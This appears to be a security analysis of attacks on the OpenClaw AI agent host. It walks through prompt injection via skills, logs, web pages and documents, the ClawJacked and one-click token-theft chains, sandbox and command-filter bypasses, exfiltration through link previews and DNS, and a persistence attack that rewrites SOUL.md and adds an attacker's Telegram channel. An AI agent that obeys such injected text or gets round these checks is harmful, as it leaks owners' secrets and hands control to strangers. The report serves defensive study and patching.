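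The Twilio exception was an option documented as "less secure". The developers knew they were giving up some security, but an operator reading that phrase wouldn't learn that a stranger may now be able to send the agent messages. The fix removes the exception. Digital Watch's *OpenClaw vulnerabilities exposed by AI-powered code scanner* reports a similar case, in which a webhook handler without proper verification accepted forged requests.

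A forged request can name any sender, including one whose permanent identifier is on the allowlist, so matching identities correctly does not protect against forgery. A valid signature proves that the platform sent the message, but not that the sender should have access. A host therefore needs to check both the signature and the allowlist before it acts. Corgea, a security company that tracks OpenClaw advisories, lists a flaw in the adapter for the Chinese messaging service QQ that let some commands skip the allowlist because the adapter handled them before checking it.

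An attacker who forges a webhook request can write to the agent as a trusted user but usually can't read the replies, because the host normally sends them through the real platform to the real account. To get data, the attacker must therefore make the agent send it somewhere else. The impersonated user may also notice replies to questions they never asked.

### Skills and plugin code

A skill gets its authority from where the host puts its text. At the start of a session, OpenClaw reads the skill's instruction file from disk and copies the text unchanged into the context, alongside the operator's rules. Suwansathit and colleagues found no marking that would let the model tell the operator's instructions from those of a stranger who published a skill.

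OpenClaw is designed this way because a skill tells the agent how to do something and would be useless if the agent treated its text only as information. OpenClaw is built on the assumption that the operator chose the skill and therefore wants what it contains. But an operator who has read a marketplace description has agreed only to the function described, and the file may contain much more.

Suwansathit and colleagues found that the installation process did not check a signature or a cryptographic fingerprint of the files. Such checks would stop someone from altering a skill on its way to the user, but a publisher could still sign a hostile skill, so somebody still has to decide whether to trust the author.

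Suwansathit and colleagues write that skills run in the same process context as the operator. That description blurs the difference between text and code. A skill's text does nothing until the model reads it and requests a tool. The model may ignore the text, and any command the text asks for still goes through the host's command policy, weak as that policy is. Plugin code runs as soon as the host loads it, regardless of what the model decides, and can do whatever the host's process has permission to do. According to OSV's Slack record, OpenClaw's maintainers treat installed plugins as trusted, so they would not count a plugin's misuse of its ordinary access as breaking a boundary.

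An attacker can also use a flaw in the host to get code loaded. One critical advisory covered path traversal during plugin installation, where file names in a package cause the installer to write outside the intended folder. A high-severity advisory covered unsafe loading of hook modules, which are pieces of code that the host runs when certain events occur. Both are failures of the host's checks, whereas a persuasive skill text exploits the trust that the host gives to every skill.

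A skill can also get code onto the machine through the user. The text of one malicious skill presented a program as a prerequisite for looking up share prices, and the agent was meant to pass the installation instructions on to the user. The user would then run the program outside the host, where the command policy has no effect.

An attacker who writes a text-only skill gains influence over the model in every session that loads the skill, until someone removes it. Plugin code gives an attacker more access than a skill, a conversation or a session does, because it already runs on the machine. The attacker can use it to read files or send data out directly, and may never need to send the agent any text.

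### Names, logs and pages that the agent reads

Text can also reach the model through fields other than messages. Suwansathit and colleagues describe four such flaws in OpenClaw. OpenClaw put Slack channel metadata, the information describing a channel, into the system prompt. It copied headers from the error-tracking service Sentry into the context word for word. It displayed the names of linked resources as if they were part of the agent's memory, and it included parts of file paths in its description of the workspace.

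The Slack case is the most serious in principle because an attacker who can edit a channel's metadata, such as its name, could add text to the system prompt, where the operator's rules go, without sending the agent a message. An allowlist of senders doesn't block this route because it only checks who wrote a message.

Moving such text out of the system prompt removes the authority it had there, but the text stays in the context, where the model can still follow it. If the agent doesn't need the field, leaving it out is safer. File names are harder to leave out because an agent that manages documents needs them.

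According to The Hacker News (2026), a log-poisoning flaw in OpenClaw meant attackers could write content into its log files by sending requests to a gateway that was reachable from the internet. The agent reads these logs when it troubleshoots certain tasks, so a user who asked why something had failed might lead it to text that an attacker had already planted. The maintainers fixed the flaw in version 2026.2.13, released on 14 February 2026.

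The attacker in this case needed an exposed gateway, an agent that later opened the log, and a model that treated the passage as operational information. Eye Security, a security company quoted by The Hacker News, expected manipulated troubleshooting, possible disclosure of data from the context and misuse of connected services, but not an instant takeover. That assessment fits an entry point through which the attacker can only influence the model. The damage depends on which tools the agent can use while it reads the log.

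Web pages, emails and shared documents work the same way, but they give the attacker far more room to write. *The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents* (Mudryi, Chaklosh and Wójcik, 2025) tested Browser Use, an open-source agent that operates a web browser. Such agents read either a page's underlying structure or an image of the page. An agent that reads the structure may take in text that a person looking at the page would not see.

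Mudryi and colleagues found that untrusted page content could redirect the agent and that its check on which domains it could visit could be bypassed. The two flaws are more useful to an attacker together. If the domain check works, a redirected agent can visit only approved sites, so it has few places to send the data it holds. A faulty check does no harm until something gives the agent a reason to visit a hostile site, which the page content can do.

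An attacker who enters through content usually can't answer the model's questions or correct a wrong guess, so the text has to contain everything the attack needs. But the attacker can use the same text against every agent that reads it.

### From a web page to the gateway

In February 2026, the security company Oasis Security showed that a web page could take over an OpenClaw gateway on the visitor's computer without first manipulating a model. The company named the attack ClawJacked and describes it in *OpenClaw Vulnerability* (2026). The gateway was at its default setting, which accepts connections only over loopback, the network address a computer uses to reach itself, so an outsider could not connect to it directly but the user's browser could.

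The victim opens a hostile page in an ordinary browser, and a script on the page opens a connection to the gateway. Browsers normally stop a page from reading another site's data, but they don't apply this rule to WebSockets, a type of connection that stays open in both directions. The browser only reports which site the page came from, and the receiving program has to decide whether to accept the connection. OpenClaw's gateway checked the site for its own web dashboard and chat widget, but exempted other clients, such as the command line and the phone apps, because they don't run in a browser. Luz (2026) explains in *Your Browser Is a Backdoor to Your AI Agent* that each client declared its own type, so a hostile page could claim to be an exempt client.

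Next, the script guesses the gateway's password. OpenClaw limited password attempts to ten a minute, followed by a five-minute lockout, but it exempted connections from the same machine and did not count their failures. In Luz's laboratory test, the script made over 300 guesses a second, enough to try a list of 10,000 likely passwords in about half a minute. With the limit in force, the lockouts alone would have added about three and a half days, and the user would have had to keep the page open the whole time.

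Luz's conclusion that no password chosen by a person would survive this attack is true of common passwords, but guessing eight randomly picked lowercase letters would take up to 22 years at 300 guesses a second. The gateway could also use a long random token instead of a password, and installations that did were not exposed to this attack.

The script uses the password to register as a trusted device. A new device normally needs the user's approval, but the gateway silently approved devices on the same machine. The attacker now has an authenticated session with administrator rights, and the user has seen nothing unusual.

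The guessing limit and the device approval both exempted connections from the same machine, on the assumption that these come from someone the user trusts. The connection was local in the network sense because the browser runs on the user's computer, but web security goes by where the page came from, which was a stranger's server. The Twilio exception had also relied on the network sense of "local".

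According to Luz, Chrome and Edge had by then begun asking users for permission before a page contacted the local network, but not yet for WebSocket connections. Firefox's permission prompt covered WebSockets but was switched off for most users. Safari blocked the connection if the hostile page was loaded over HTTPS, as most pages are.

OpenClaw's maintainers released a fix within a day, in version 2026.2.25. OSV's *GHSA-jmmg-jqc7-5qf4* (2026) lists three changes. The gateway now checks which site a direct browser connection comes from, regardless of the client type it declares. It also limits password guesses from browsers, even on the same machine, and no longer silently approves the devices behind such connections. The origin check alone would stop the attack as Oasis Security described it, but the other two changes still matter if someone bypasses that check.

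The earlier fix did not change how connections through a trusted proxy were handled, and the maintainers corrected a flaw in those connections in version 2026.3.11. Corgea lists another flaw in which a gateway with a proxy on the same machine could accept forged identity information from a local source. The maintainers had narrowed their assumption about local connections but still relied on it in some places.

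Oasis Security calls the result equivalent to a full compromise of a developer's workstation. But according to OSV's record, which contains the project's own advisory, the attack works only if the victim opens the page, the gateway uses a password, and the attacker guesses it. In its demonstration, Oasis Security logged in with full permissions and exchanged messages with the agent. It inferred the further damage, such as stealing files or running commands on connected devices, from what such a session permits. The inference is reasonable for a host with broad permissions, but the outcome on any one machine depends on its settings.

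An attacker with an authenticated session can message the agent as its owner would, or use the gateway's own functions to read logs, list connected devices and change settings. If the model refuses a request, the attacker may be able to reach the same goal through the gateway functions instead.

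## How does a first foothold lead to credentials and control of the machine?

An attacker who can only supply text for the model to read must get the model to carry out every further step. With a stolen credential, the attacker no longer needs the model, because OpenClaw's gateway carries out a request with a valid bearer token as if it came from the operator.

Attackers therefore usually use a credential to move from one surface to another, and they can also use one to reach the model again. GitLab's *GHSA-943q-mwmv-hhvh* (2026) describes a web address on the gateway that the developers intended for a limited set of tools. Anyone with gateway authentication could use it to start new agent sessions or send messages into existing ones.

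To use a stolen gateway token, the attacker must still be able to connect to that gateway, whereas a key for a cloud service works from any computer. By default, OpenClaw's gateway accepts connections only from its own machine.

### From a tool call to a command on the machine

The gateway chain that Suwansathit and colleagues describe begins with a tool call from a model under the attacker's influence and ends with the attacker's program running on the machine.

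The first flaw was in the code that sends messages on the agent's behalf. This code connected to whatever gateway address its caller supplied. The developers had assumed that all callers were trustworthy, but the agent was also a caller, so an attacker who steered the model could make the host connect to a server of the attacker's choosing. The fix makes the code ignore the supplied address and use the gateway in the host's settings.

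The second flaw leaked the token. The tool that the model uses to operate the gateway also accepted an address, and the developers relied on convention to keep that address safe. The host sends its token while setting up a connection, so the attacker's server received the token as soon as the host tried to connect. With the fix, the host checks the address against a short list that it builds from the gateway's port, the usual names for the local machine and any remote gateway the operator has configured. If the address isn't on the list, the host returns an error without connecting.

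The third flaw let an attacker with the token take control of the machine. The gateway has a general function for passing commands to connected machines, and this function also accepted the commands that read and change the approval rules. The developers had assumed that anyone allowed to run commands was also allowed to decide which commands need approval. The attacker could therefore add a program to the permanent list of approved commands, and the host would then run it without requesting approval. The maintainers removed both commands from the function and made it explicitly reject them.

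Suwansathit and colleagues reconstructed this chain from the patches and do not report running it. A test on a default installation would have shown that an attacker who receives the token on a distant server can't present it to the gateway, which accepts only local connections. The third link therefore works only if the operator has exposed the gateway or the attacker has another way to reach it. The study calls the whole path unauthenticated, which is true of the attacker's starting position but leaves out this condition.

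The first two flaws also look more like alternatives than successive steps. According to the study, each could send an authenticated connection to the attacker's server, so patching one would have left the other open.

The study rates the advisories in the chain as moderate or high. However, BeyondMachines' summary of 67 issues catalogued by Germany's federal cybersecurity agency lists a critical code-execution flaw in the same command function. That flaw appears to be the third link in the chain. BeyondMachines urges users to install version 2026.2.14 or later.

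A smaller version of the redirection flaw appeared in July. According to GitLab's *GHSA-grc3-2j34-p6gm* (2026), another message function could send gateway credentials to an address the model supplied. The address had to be on the same machine, so an attacker would need a program already listening there to collect them.

### One click in a browser

CVE-2026-25253 also leaked the gateway token to an attacker's server, but that flaw was in OpenClaw's web dashboard and did not involve the model. The two flaws are easy to confuse, especially because Suwansathit and colleagues list the tool-call flaw under the dashboard flaw's advisory number in their references.

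The security company depthfirst explains the dashboard flaw in *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026). RCE, or remote code execution, means running commands on somebody else's machine. The dashboard took a gateway address from the link that opened it, saved the address and immediately connected to it, sending the stored token. These steps are harmless as long as the address is correct.

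According to depthfirst, the token alone had limited value. If the gateway was exposed to the internet, the attacker could read the victim's data and act on their behalf. But the attacker could not reach a gateway on the victim's own computer, had not escaped any sandbox and could not yet run arbitrary commands.

A second flaw let a script on the hostile page connect to the gateway from inside the victim's browser and log in with the stolen token, because the gateway did not check which website a browser connection came from. The later ClawJacked attack took a similar route with a guessed password. According to the project's advisory, which GitLab reproduces, even gateways listening only on loopback were exposed.

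After that, the attacker needed no flaw in the sandbox, because the token carried administrator rights and the right to change approvals. The script could turn off the confirmation prompts and have commands run directly on the machine instead of in a container. MITRE (2026), which maintains the ATT&CK catalogue, considers this use of the host's own settings the unique feature of the attack.

The Hacker News (2026) quotes an advisory from Steinberger that describes the same sequence. Version 2026.1.29, released on 30 January 2026, fixes the flaw by making the dashboard ask the user before it connects to a new gateway. Owners who suspect a leak should also replace the token, because the update does not invalidate stolen copies.

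### Four flaws around a sandbox

In May 2026 the data-security company Cyera disclosed four flaws that an attacker could use after getting code to run inside OpenShell, one of the sandbox systems that OpenClaw supports. Cyera's *Claw Chain* (2026) lists a malicious plugin, a prompt injection or another compromised input as possible ways to get code running there.

One flaw then let the attacker read files outside the sandbox, and another exposed environment variables, where hosts often keep keys. The third flaw was in a service that offers tools to programs on the same machine. Each request included a field indicating whether the caller was the owner, and the service didn't verify it. A program with a valid token could therefore identify itself as the owner and change the gateway's settings or schedule tasks. The fourth flaw let the attacker write files outside the sandbox, for example to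 plant a backdoor.

The fix for the ownership flaw gives owners and other callers separate tokens and uses only the token to determine whether a caller is an owner, according to the advisory quoted in *Four OpenClaw Flaws Enable Data Theft, Privilege Escalation, and Persistence* (The Hacker News, 2026). Version 2026.4.22 fixes all four flaws.

Cyera writes that an attacker can use three of the Claw Chain flaws in parallel from the same foothold, although press accounts present the chain as a sequence. The Next Web's *Four OpenClaw flaws let attackers steal data, escalate privileges, and plant backdoors* divides it into four stages. An attacker who only wants the keys doesn't need owner rights, so fixing the ownership flaw alone would not have protected the keys. Denying the attacker the foothold would have stopped the whole attack.

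Cyera also reports about 65,000 or 180,000 OpenClaw servers visible from the internet, depending on the search engine. Neither number measures how many hosts were vulnerable to Claw Chain, because the chain requires OpenShell and doesn't have to start at a public address.

### A WhatsApp message

The Hacker News' *Researcher Details WhatsApp-to-Host Attack Chain Using Three OpenClaw Flaws* (2026) describes the third chain, reported by the security researcher Chinmohan Nayak. According to Nayak, a WhatsApp message from outside could lead to commands running on the machine. The chain uses three OpenClaw flaws, two with a severity of 8.8 out of 10 and one with 8.4. OpenClaw version 2026.6.6 fixes all three.

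According to Secure Blink, one of the three let dangerous environment variables through a filter that should have removed them. Another involved Git, the standard tool for copying and tracking code. Git can start a helper program to fetch a repository, and an attacker could abuse this feature to run commands. The third involved mounting, which makes the machine's folders available inside a sandbox. The host refused to mount certain folders that contain keys but allowed the larger folder around them.

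An attacker who mounted the folder that holds all users' home directories could read login keys and cloud credentials. Nayak adds that another system folder gave access to the control socket of Docker, the program that runs the containers. Anyone who can send commands to that socket can take over the machine.

OpenClaw's maintainers are more cautious, writing in their advisories that the practical effect depends on the operator's configuration and on whether less trusted input can reach the affected code. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-62200*, the US government's record for the Git flaw, the flaw likewise matters only if the feature is enabled and reachable. The severity rating in Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-57902 · Openclaw · Openclaw* (2026) assumes an attacker who already has some limited rights, which fits an accepted WhatsApp contact better than a stranger.

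The Hacker News does not explain how each flaw enables the next. If the agent is allowed to run Git directly on the machine, the Git flaw alone could be enough for code execution, and the attacker wouldn't have to escape a sandbox. The three flaws may therefore be different routes for different configurations, with only some attacks using all three.

| | CVE-2026-25253 (February 2026) | Claw Chain (May 2026) | WhatsApp-to-host chain (July 2026) |
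|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | A link or web page that the victim opens | A plugin, injection or other input that gets code running in OpenShell | A WhatsApp message to the agent |
| Credential step | The dashboard sends the gateway token to the attacker | The attacker reads keys and uses a valid token to claim owner rights | The attacker reads login keys and cloud credentials in a mounted folder |
| Boundary crossed | From a website to the local gateway, then from the container to the machine | From the sandbox to the machine's files, and from ordinary to owner rights | From the chat to commands on the machine, and from the sandbox to its files |
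| Reported result | Commands on the machine | Stolen data, control of the agent, lasting changes | Stolen credentials, commands on the machine |
| First fixed version | 2026.1.29 | 2026.4.22 | 2026.6.6 |

### When the filter and the shell disagree

OpenClaw's command filter judges a command by its text, but a different program, the shell, later interprets that text and runs it. Let r(c) be what the filter takes command c to mean, s(c) what the machine actually does, and P the set of permitted actions. An attacker can bypass the filter with any command for which

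r(c) ∈ P but s(c) ∉ P.

In each of the three bypasses that the maintainers patched in February 2026, r and s diverged in a different way. In the first, the shell joined two lines that the filter had read separately, so the filter missed a command split across them. The patched version rejects text with such line breaks.

The second involved BusyBox, a single program that contains many small tools, including a shell. OpenClaw recorded an operator's permanent approval under BusyBox's name. If the operator had approved one shell command run through BusyBox, the agent could run any other shell command through it without asking. The maintainers had to write a new module that identifies the tool BusyBox is running.

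In the third, the filter blocked a dangerous option by its full name, but many Unix tools also accept a shortened name if it is unambiguous. The filter now expands shortened names before checking them.

Suwansathit and colleagues propose either a filter that interprets commands as the shell would or a mode that starts approved programs directly, without a shell. The direct mode is simpler, but it would have stopped only the first of these bypasses, because BusyBox and the tools that accept shortened options interpret their own arguments with or without a shell.

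Direct execution would have helped with some later flaws, though. The environment-variable flaw in Claw Chain arose because the shell replaced parts of a command with secret values after OpenClaw had approved the text. GitLab's *GHSA-mhq8-78pj-5j79* (2026) describes a similar case from July, in which an argument that looked harmless could expand into extra words and name a file. According to the entry, this flaw affects only paired machines with automatic approval for certain commands and does not allow an unauthenticated takeover.

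Reading a command's text correctly isn't always enough, because environment variables can change what an approved command does. OpenClaw removes dangerous variables using a list of forbidden names, but researchers kept finding names missing from it. Vulners' *CVE-2026-41332* records variables that could point Git or Amazon's cloud tool to configuration files under an attacker's control, a gap fixed in version 2026.3.28. Vulners' *CVE-2026-41915* records another gap, fixed in version 2026.4.8. Version 2026.6.6, released in June, fixed the one that Nayak reported. OSV's *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr* (2026) records that the list of settings the agent may not change was also out of date until the maintainers fixed it in version 2026.4.23.

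Filter bypasses matter most to operators who limit which commands an agent can run without approval. If a host runs any command without asking, an attacker who steers the model doesn't need a bypass. Some bypasses also require an unusual setting. For example, the one in GitLab's *GHSA-8mf7-vv8w-hjr2* (2026) works only if the operator has added a general-purpose interpreter, such as Python, to the list of safe programs.

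### Sandbox settings that the agent could influence

A sandbox fails if someone inside it can influence how the host sets it up. OpenClaw originally passed its sandbox settings to Docker without checking them, because the developers assumed the operator had written them. But Suwansathit and colleagues point out that a hostile plugin, an altered configuration file or an agent session with access to the settings could also supply them.

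The most dangerous setting mounted Docker's control socket inside the sandbox. A program there could use the socket to start a new container with full rights and access to the whole disk. Other settings connected the sandbox to the machine's own network or turned off protections in the operating system. The fix added 691 lines of code and removed six, and it includes a new 208-line module that checks settings before Docker receives them. Suwansathit and colleagues infer from this that the sandbox had relied entirely on Docker's defaults.

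Folder checks are easy to get half right. If b is a forbidden folder, the host has to refuse a requested folder p in two cases:

p lies inside b, or b lies inside p.

According to Nayak, OpenClaw's code checked only the first case, but Suwansathit and colleagues describe the February fix as already covering both. A later change may have removed the second check, the check may never have applied to the folders Nayak used, or Suwansathit and colleagues may have misread the patch.

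The attacker in the one-click chain could use the stolen token to move commands out of the sandbox through the gateway's ordinary functions, so they did not need to influence the sandbox from inside. A strong sandbox is therefore little help if an attacker can separately steal the credential that controls it.

### Changing a file between check and use

The read and write flaws in Claw Chain are race conditions, in which the result depends on which of two programs acts first. The host checked that a file name led to a permitted place, then used the name again to open the file. Between the check and the opening, a program in the sandbox could replace the file with a symbolic link (a pointer to another file) that led outside the sandbox, and the host would open the file it pointed to.

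If T(n, t) is the file that name n leads to at time t, the check protects the host only if

T(n, t₁) = T(n, t₂),

where t₁ is the time of the check and t₂ the time of use. The usual remedy is to open the file once, check the file that is now open, and never look up the name again.

An attacker may have only a very short time to act, but a program can retry quickly. In a hypothetical case where each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 300 attempts is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The attacker needs a program inside the sandbox that can change files at the right moment, so a line of chat text is enough only if it leads the agent to run such a program.

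The Hacker News gives two severity scores for the write flaw, 9.6 and 6.3. The first would count as critical and the second as medium.

Suwansathit and colleagues count eight advisories in which OpenClaw checked a path before working out where it led. An attacker could then use a prepared archive to place files outside the intended folder on the first attempt, without having to exploit a race condition.

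### Control without a stolen credential

An attacker can sometimes run code on the machine without obtaining any credential. *BrokenClaw Part 2* (veganmosfet, 2026) describes an attack that begins with an email. OpenClaw gave the email to a helper agent in a sandbox, and text in the email made the helper forward a second set of instructions to the main agent outside the sandbox. The main agent followed them by downloading a plugin from the attacker and restarting the gateway, which loaded the plugin and ran its code.

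The sandbox restricted what the helper could do but not what it could write to the main agent. This is another case of the confused deputy problem, since the main agent was already allowed to install the plugin and the attacker didn't have to steal a token.

veganmosfet ran the attack on version 2026.2.14 and three later versions from the same month, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the model. The attack needed an agent connected to Gmail and two models that each followed hostile text. With a stolen token, the attacker in the one-click chain didn't need to persuade any model. But replacing every token on veganmosfet's test machine would not have prevented this attack.

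### How much is "full takeover"?

A headline about full takeover can mean control of the agent, the ability to run commands with the host software's rights, or administrator control of the whole computer. If OpenClaw runs under an ordinary user account, an attacker who can run commands with its rights gets that user's files and logins, but not automatically the rest of the system.

The one-click chain comes closest to what the headlines suggest. It required no earlier access, took one visit to a hostile page, and worked even against a gateway that accepted only local connections. The browser had to hold a stored gateway token, as it would if the owner used the dashboard. The severity rating in GCVE's *GHSA-g8p2-7wf7-98mq* (2026) likewise lists user action as required but no prior rights. MITRE's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) includes a 3 February assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA,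 which found that the technical impact was total but that attackers could not automate the attack. depthfirst built the chain through to running a command, so the evidence for it goes beyond inference from patches.

eSecurity Planet's *OpenClaw Vulnerabilities Could Enable Full AI Agent Takeover* covers Claw Chain, and "agent takeover" is a fair description of what owner rights allow. But the attacker must first have code running in OpenShell, and the ownership step also needs a valid token. Getting code to run there may be easier than it sounds. If the agent can run commands in its sandbox, a successful prompt injection can start the attacker's program. eSecurity Planet adds that Cyera did not report any use of the flaws in real attacks.

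Both the WhatsApp chain and Claw Chain can begin with text that misleads the model, so the difference The Hacker News emphasises, that the WhatsApp attacker needs no prior foothold, is smaller than it seems. The WhatsApp attacker still needs an account that the agent accepts, and by default an unknown sender has to wait for the operator's approval. A single message from a stranger would therefore work only if the host's owner had relaxed the default rules or the sender check had failed. The Hacker News advises operators to remove the command tool from agents that face a chat channel, which suggests that the attack relies on that tool.

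How much an attacker gains from the flaws also depends on whether OpenClaw asks the user before running dangerous commands. According to depthfirst, it did in early 2026, but the maintainers' later documentation describes a default without such prompts. On a host with the later default and no sandbox, an accepted contact can execute code without the flaws by persuading the model to run a command, and updating to 2026.6.6 would not change that.

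## How does stolen data leave the host, and how does the attacker keep access?

An attacker who gets the agent to read a token gains nothing until a copy leaves the host. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) writes the conditions for such a leak as

S ∧ T ∧ A ∧ E ∧ R

where ∧ means "and". S is access to a secret, T the event that sets the attack off, A the authority to propose or carry out an action, E an open egress path, and R an attacker able to receive and decode the result. As with the lethal trifecta, removing one condition is enough, but E holds as soon as a single path is open:

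E = e₁ ∨ e₂ ∨ … ∨ eₙ

where ∨ means "or" and each e is one way out of the host. An owner who relies on blocking egress therefore has to control every path.

### The ways out of a host

| Egress path | Where the data travels | Who passes it on |
|---|---|---|
| Web fetch | In the requested address or the body of the request | The host |
| Link preview | In a link inside the agent's reply | The chat service |
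| Email or message to an outsider | In the text or an attachment | The mail or messaging service |
| Shell command or other tool call | In whatever the program sends | A program that the agent starts |
| Name lookup | In the name of a server that the host tries to find | The internet's naming system |
| Chat reply | In the visible text, or encoded within it | Nobody, if the attacker can read the chat |

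An agent can leak data by fetching a web page. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) points out that a website receives the full address requested and commonly logs it. If the agent has put a token in that address, the attacker can read the token in the log, even if the page doesn't exist.

Name lookups can carry stolen data out in a similar way. To find a server, a computer sends the server's name to the domain name system (DNS), and the query can end up at a machine the attacker runs. A filter that inspects only web requests would miss that query.

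An agent can leak data through link previews even if it has no web tool. Slack, Discord and similar services fetch any link posted in a chat to show its title and an image. In *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks*, Willison (2024) described how an injected agent could post a link to the attacker's server with private data in the URL, so that the service would send the data when it fetched the preview. PromptArmor reports in *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* that OpenClaw was vulnerable to this attack with its default Telegram settings. Receiving the agent's reply was enough to leak the data, even if the user never clicked the link.

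The preview requests that PromptArmor logged came from the chat services' own programs, so a firewall on the host would see only an ordinary message to Telegram. A rule that lets the agent message its owner would also let the data out.

OpenClaw has a setting that turns off link previews in Telegram, and Slack lets an app do the same for its own messages. But the link still appears in the chat, and the data leaves if the user clicks it. The attacker could also have the agent send an email. Closing one path can still help, because the others may need a click or leave a visible message.

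The security company Radware showed the same shift in ChatGPT. It found a way to get data out even after OpenAI had restricted how the assistant could add data to web addresses, according to eWeek's *A ‘Zombie’ AI Attack Shows How ChatGPT Can Leak Your Secrets*.

OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* describes a check that detects when information from the conversation is about to be sent to a third party, and then either asks the user or blocks the transfer. The same check covers page visits and bookmarks in OpenAI's browser, and searches and page visits in its research tool. On a self-hosted agent, such a check would also have to cover programs that the agent starts from the command line.

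### The silent egress experiment

In *Silent Egress* (February 2026), Lan, Kaul and colleagues measured how often a hostile page could make an agent send out a secret. They built a test agent that fetches a web address and adds the page's text to its context. The agent used Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model with about seven billion parameters, running on their own hardware. One server delivered the hostile pages, and another stood in for the attacker's server and recorded what it received.

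In every run, the user asked for a summary of a web page, the secret was already in the agent's context, and the system prompt contained little more than the format for tool calls. Lan and colleagues varied three things: where the hostile text appeared (the page's title, description field, body or link text), whether the agent reached the page directly or through redirects, and whether the text asked for the secret in one request or four pieces. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times, for a total of 480 runs.

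The attacker's server received a request in 423 runs (88.1%). The paper's summary reports a leak probability of about 0.89, which matches the figure for redirected pages. The figure for direct fetches was 0.88, so redirects made almost no difference. In 120 further runs with harmless pages, the agent never contacted the attacker's server.

In 95% of the successful attacks, the answer shown to the user was harmless and the data left only through the web request, so someone checking only the answer would have missed those attacks. The 95% is not the measured error rate of any particular checking program.

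### Splitting the secret

Splitting a secret over several requests makes each request look less suspicious, but it also gives the model more chances to fail. Lan and colleagues attribute the lower success rate of splitting to longer instructions and the need to keep track of the pieces. The counts in the first row below are sums over their configurations.

| | Secret in one request | Secret in four pieces |
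|---|---|---|
| Runs in which a request reached the attacker | 238 of 240 (99%) | 185 of 240 (77%) |
| Runs with sensitive data in the first request | 96.7% | 26.3% |
| Runs with sensitive data in the first three requests | 96.7% | 15.8% |

The fall from 96.7% to 26.3% is the paper's main evidence that splitting stolen data across requests hides the theft from filters that inspect one request at a time. But the last figure in the table cannot be right as defined. A run that leaks data in its first request has also leaked data within its first three, so the percentage can't fall from one row to the next. The paper also counts any fragment of the secret as sensitive data, so either many of the requests contained no part of it or the measurement missed fragments.

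The 77% also doesn't measure how often the attacker got the whole secret, because it counts every run in which at least one request arrived. The paper's illustration splits a 20-character key into four pieces of four characters, which leaves out the last four, and an incomplete key may be useless to the attacker.

### Controls in the prompt and on the network

Lan and colleagues then tested defences on one configuration, in which the hostile text was in the body of a directly fetched page and the secret was sent in a single request. Each row below covers 30 runs.

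| Defence | Runs in which the model attempted a request | Runs with a leak |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Rule in the system prompt against following web content | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Tags marking web content as untrusted | 100% | 100% |
| Rule and tags together | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| List of permitted domains | 100% | 0% |
| Filter for suspicious addresses | 83.3% | 0% |
| Filter for words such as "password" | 23.3% | 0% |
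| Filter for random-looking values | 0% | 0% |
| All defences together | 0% | 0% |

The prompt-level controls relied on the model to ignore the attacker, which it often failed to do. The rule in the system prompt stopped the leak in 10 of 30 runs. Adding the tags raised that to 13, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The model attempted the request every time, but the tool blocked it because the domain was not on the permitted list. This is good evidence for placing the control outside the model. The set-up almost guaranteed the perfect score, though, because Lan and colleagues chose an attacker's domain that was clearly not on the list. They note that a real attacker could use a compromised site that is on it. A link preview could also get around the list, because the chat service contacts the attacker's domain.

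The results for the two content filters are harder to interpret. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoids random-looking values when a filter monitors them. But a filter that checks requests after the model has written them can't affect what the model writes, unless somebody tells the model about it. They also suggest that the word filter responded in only 23.3% of runs because the model sometimes encoded the secret. If so, the encoded secrets should have got through, yet the recorded leak rate is zero.

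None of these tests used split data. The filter for random-looking values ignores values of ten characters or fewer, so four-character pieces would get through. The list of permitted domains would work equally well against split data, because it checks only the destination.

### What a small model can show

The experiment shows that a harmless answer is poor evidence that the run was harmless, and that a request can leave the host unless something outside the model stops it. Both findings depend more on how the agent is built than on which model it uses, but the 88% figure depends on how readily this particular model follows hostile text.

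Lan and colleagues call their success rates a lower bound because they used simple, undisguised instructions. But they also say the set-up favoured the attacker, since the secret was already in the context and the agent had few defences. These choices affect the result in opposite directions, so the 88% success rate is neither a lower nor an upper bound for real hosts.

They also argue that stronger models might be more vulnerable because they follow instructions better and use tools more reliably. That is possible, but developers also train newer models to resist injection. In *Pwning OpenClaw and Other Agents with Prompt Laundering* (August 2026, published by the security company IronCore Labs), Walsh reports that his direct email attacks failed against OpenClaw with a recent OpenAI model. He tested one installation, so this doesn't give a success rate for current models either, but it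 is a reason not to apply the 88% to them.

### From a document to a permanent channel

Stolen data can leave the host in seconds, but an attacker who wants to keep access needs something that lasts beyond the first injection. Zenity Labs' *OpenClaw or OpenDoor?* showed in February 2026 how a single document could give an attacker that lasting access.

In the scenario, an employee runs OpenClaw on a work computer and connects it to the company's Slack and Google accounts. The agent reads a document that starts with ordinary business text and contains hostile instructions further down. These instructions lead the agent to add a Telegram bot as a new chat channel, using a token the attacker created, and to put the attacker's account on the allowlist. From then on, the attacker can message the agent and use every permission the employee gave it.

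At this point the attacker no longer needs the document, so deleting it doesn't remove their access. The sender check on the new channel works correctly but still admits the attacker, because the attacker's account is on the list of allowed senders.

Through this channel, Zenity Labs had the agent find files, send their contents to an outside server and delete the originals. They then made the access harder to remove. OpenClaw loads SOUL.md, a file that describes the agent's identity and limits, into the context at every interaction. The agent created a Windows scheduled task that altered this file every two minutes, adding an instruction to fetch further orders from the attacker's server. Finally, the agent installed Sliver, a remote-control program that works without the agent.

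| What the attacker added | What it provides | What the owner has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Telegram channel | A chat in which the agent obeys the attacker | Remove the channel and its allowlist entry |
| Text in SOUL.md | The attacker's instructions at every interaction | Restore the file |
| Scheduled task | A new alteration of SOUL.md every two minutes | Delete the task from the operating system |
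| Remote-control program | Access to the computer without the agent | Remove the program or reinstall the system |

If the owner restores SOUL.md before deleting the scheduled task, the task will overwrite the file again within two minutes. Removing only the unfamiliar Telegram channel, the most visible sign of the attack, leaves the attacker's other three changes in place.

Zenity Labs call this a zero-click attack and say that it requires no software flaw. The employee doesn't have to click anything, but the agent does have to read the document as part of some task. There may be nothing to patch, because the agent is supposed to be able to add channels and edit files.

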